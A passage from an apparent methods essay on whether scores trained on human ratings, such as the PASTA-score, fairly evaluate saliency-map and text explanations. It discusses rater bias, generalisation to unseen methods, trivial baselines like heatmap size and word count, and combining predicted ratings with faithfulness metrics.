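These results used the language model Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o-mini, tau for travel plans was −0.03, worse than the 0.20 from simple prompting. That task had only 37 training examples, so the regression may have fit noise. None of the five tasks involved explanations of models, so it is unknown whether 80 ratings would be enough for saliency maps or counterfactuals.

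In AutoMetrics, Ryan and colleagues also improved an airline customer service agent by optimising it for a trained score, which raised its success rate on new tasks from 60 to 72 per cent. But they had trained that score on whether the agent completed its tasks. A score trained on people's opinions of explanations isn't tied in the same way to whether the explanations are true.

### What a fair test requires

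A score trained on human ratings reflects the preferences of its raters. The PASTA-score gives higher marks to explanations that match how 24 young adults in India would have explained the same predictions. In CounterEval, one model, trained separately on each person's answers, could predict three people's answers with about 90 per cent accuracy, but a fourth person's with only 66 per cent. Domnich and colleagues report that rating patterns differed with experience in machine learning or medicine. This evidence is weak, since neither difference would remain significant after a correction for testing six background factors, but a score meant for doctors should still be trained on doctors' ratings.

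A metric trained on human ratings may also be unreliable for explanations unlike those in its training data. Kazmierczak and colleagues used the PASTA-score to argue that some explanation methods produce less interpretable heatmaps for larger versions of CLIP. This may be true, but the larger versions weren't in the training data and the paper reports no human ratings of their heatmaps, so the score could be inaccurate for them.

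A fair test would therefore hold out raters and whole families of explanation methods, as well as images or scenarios. In Domnich and colleagues' study of satisfaction, a decision tree had an R² of 0.76 when the test ratings came from scenarios it had trained on, and 0.55 when the scenarios were new. Linear regression had 0.74 and 0.72, so it was slightly worse than the tree on familiar scenarios but much better on new ones.

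A comparison between a metric and human raters should measure both against the same target. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models that grade answers, does something close to this. It counts a model as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people (0.80).

Trivial predictors are equally important baselines. For saliency maps, they include the heatmap's size (the PASTA-score favours large ones), how spread out it is, and which classifier and method produced it. If ratings on Q1 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 (a guess), predicting each PASTA explanation's rating from the average for its combination of method and classifier would give a correlation of about 0.35. The PASTA-score can't use this average for a new combination, but it may benefit from similarities between the new maps and those in its training data. Its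 correlation of 0.50 is therefore less impressive than a comparison with zero suggests.

For text, length is the obvious control. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that the number of words in an explanation had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings and 0.51 with language models' ratings. Ranking explanations by word count would therefore agree with people on about 66 per cent of pairs, almost the same as the PASTA-score on Q1. If length were the only thing linking people's ratings to language models' ratings, the two would still correlate at about 0.23. Longer explanations may really be better, but measuring length doesn't require a language model.

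### Using a trained score beside a faithfulness metric

Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest plotting the PASTA-score against a faithfulness metric. This is better than averaging the two, which can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. For the classifier that recognises horses by a watermark, suppose a trained score predicts a rating of 4.8 for the map of the horse and 1.4 for the map of the watermark, or 0.95 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps' comprehensiveness scores were 0.05 and 0.80, so the unfaithful map of the horse averages 0.50 and the faithful map of the watermark averages 0.45.

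If faithfulness and predicted human rating are scored separately, a developer can first reject maps that are no more faithful than random ones, then use the predicted rating to choose among the rest. Faithful maps with low predicted ratings are worth examining more closely. This procedure depends on the quality of the faithfulness metric, so the developer should test that metric beforehand on a similar classifier with a planted cue.
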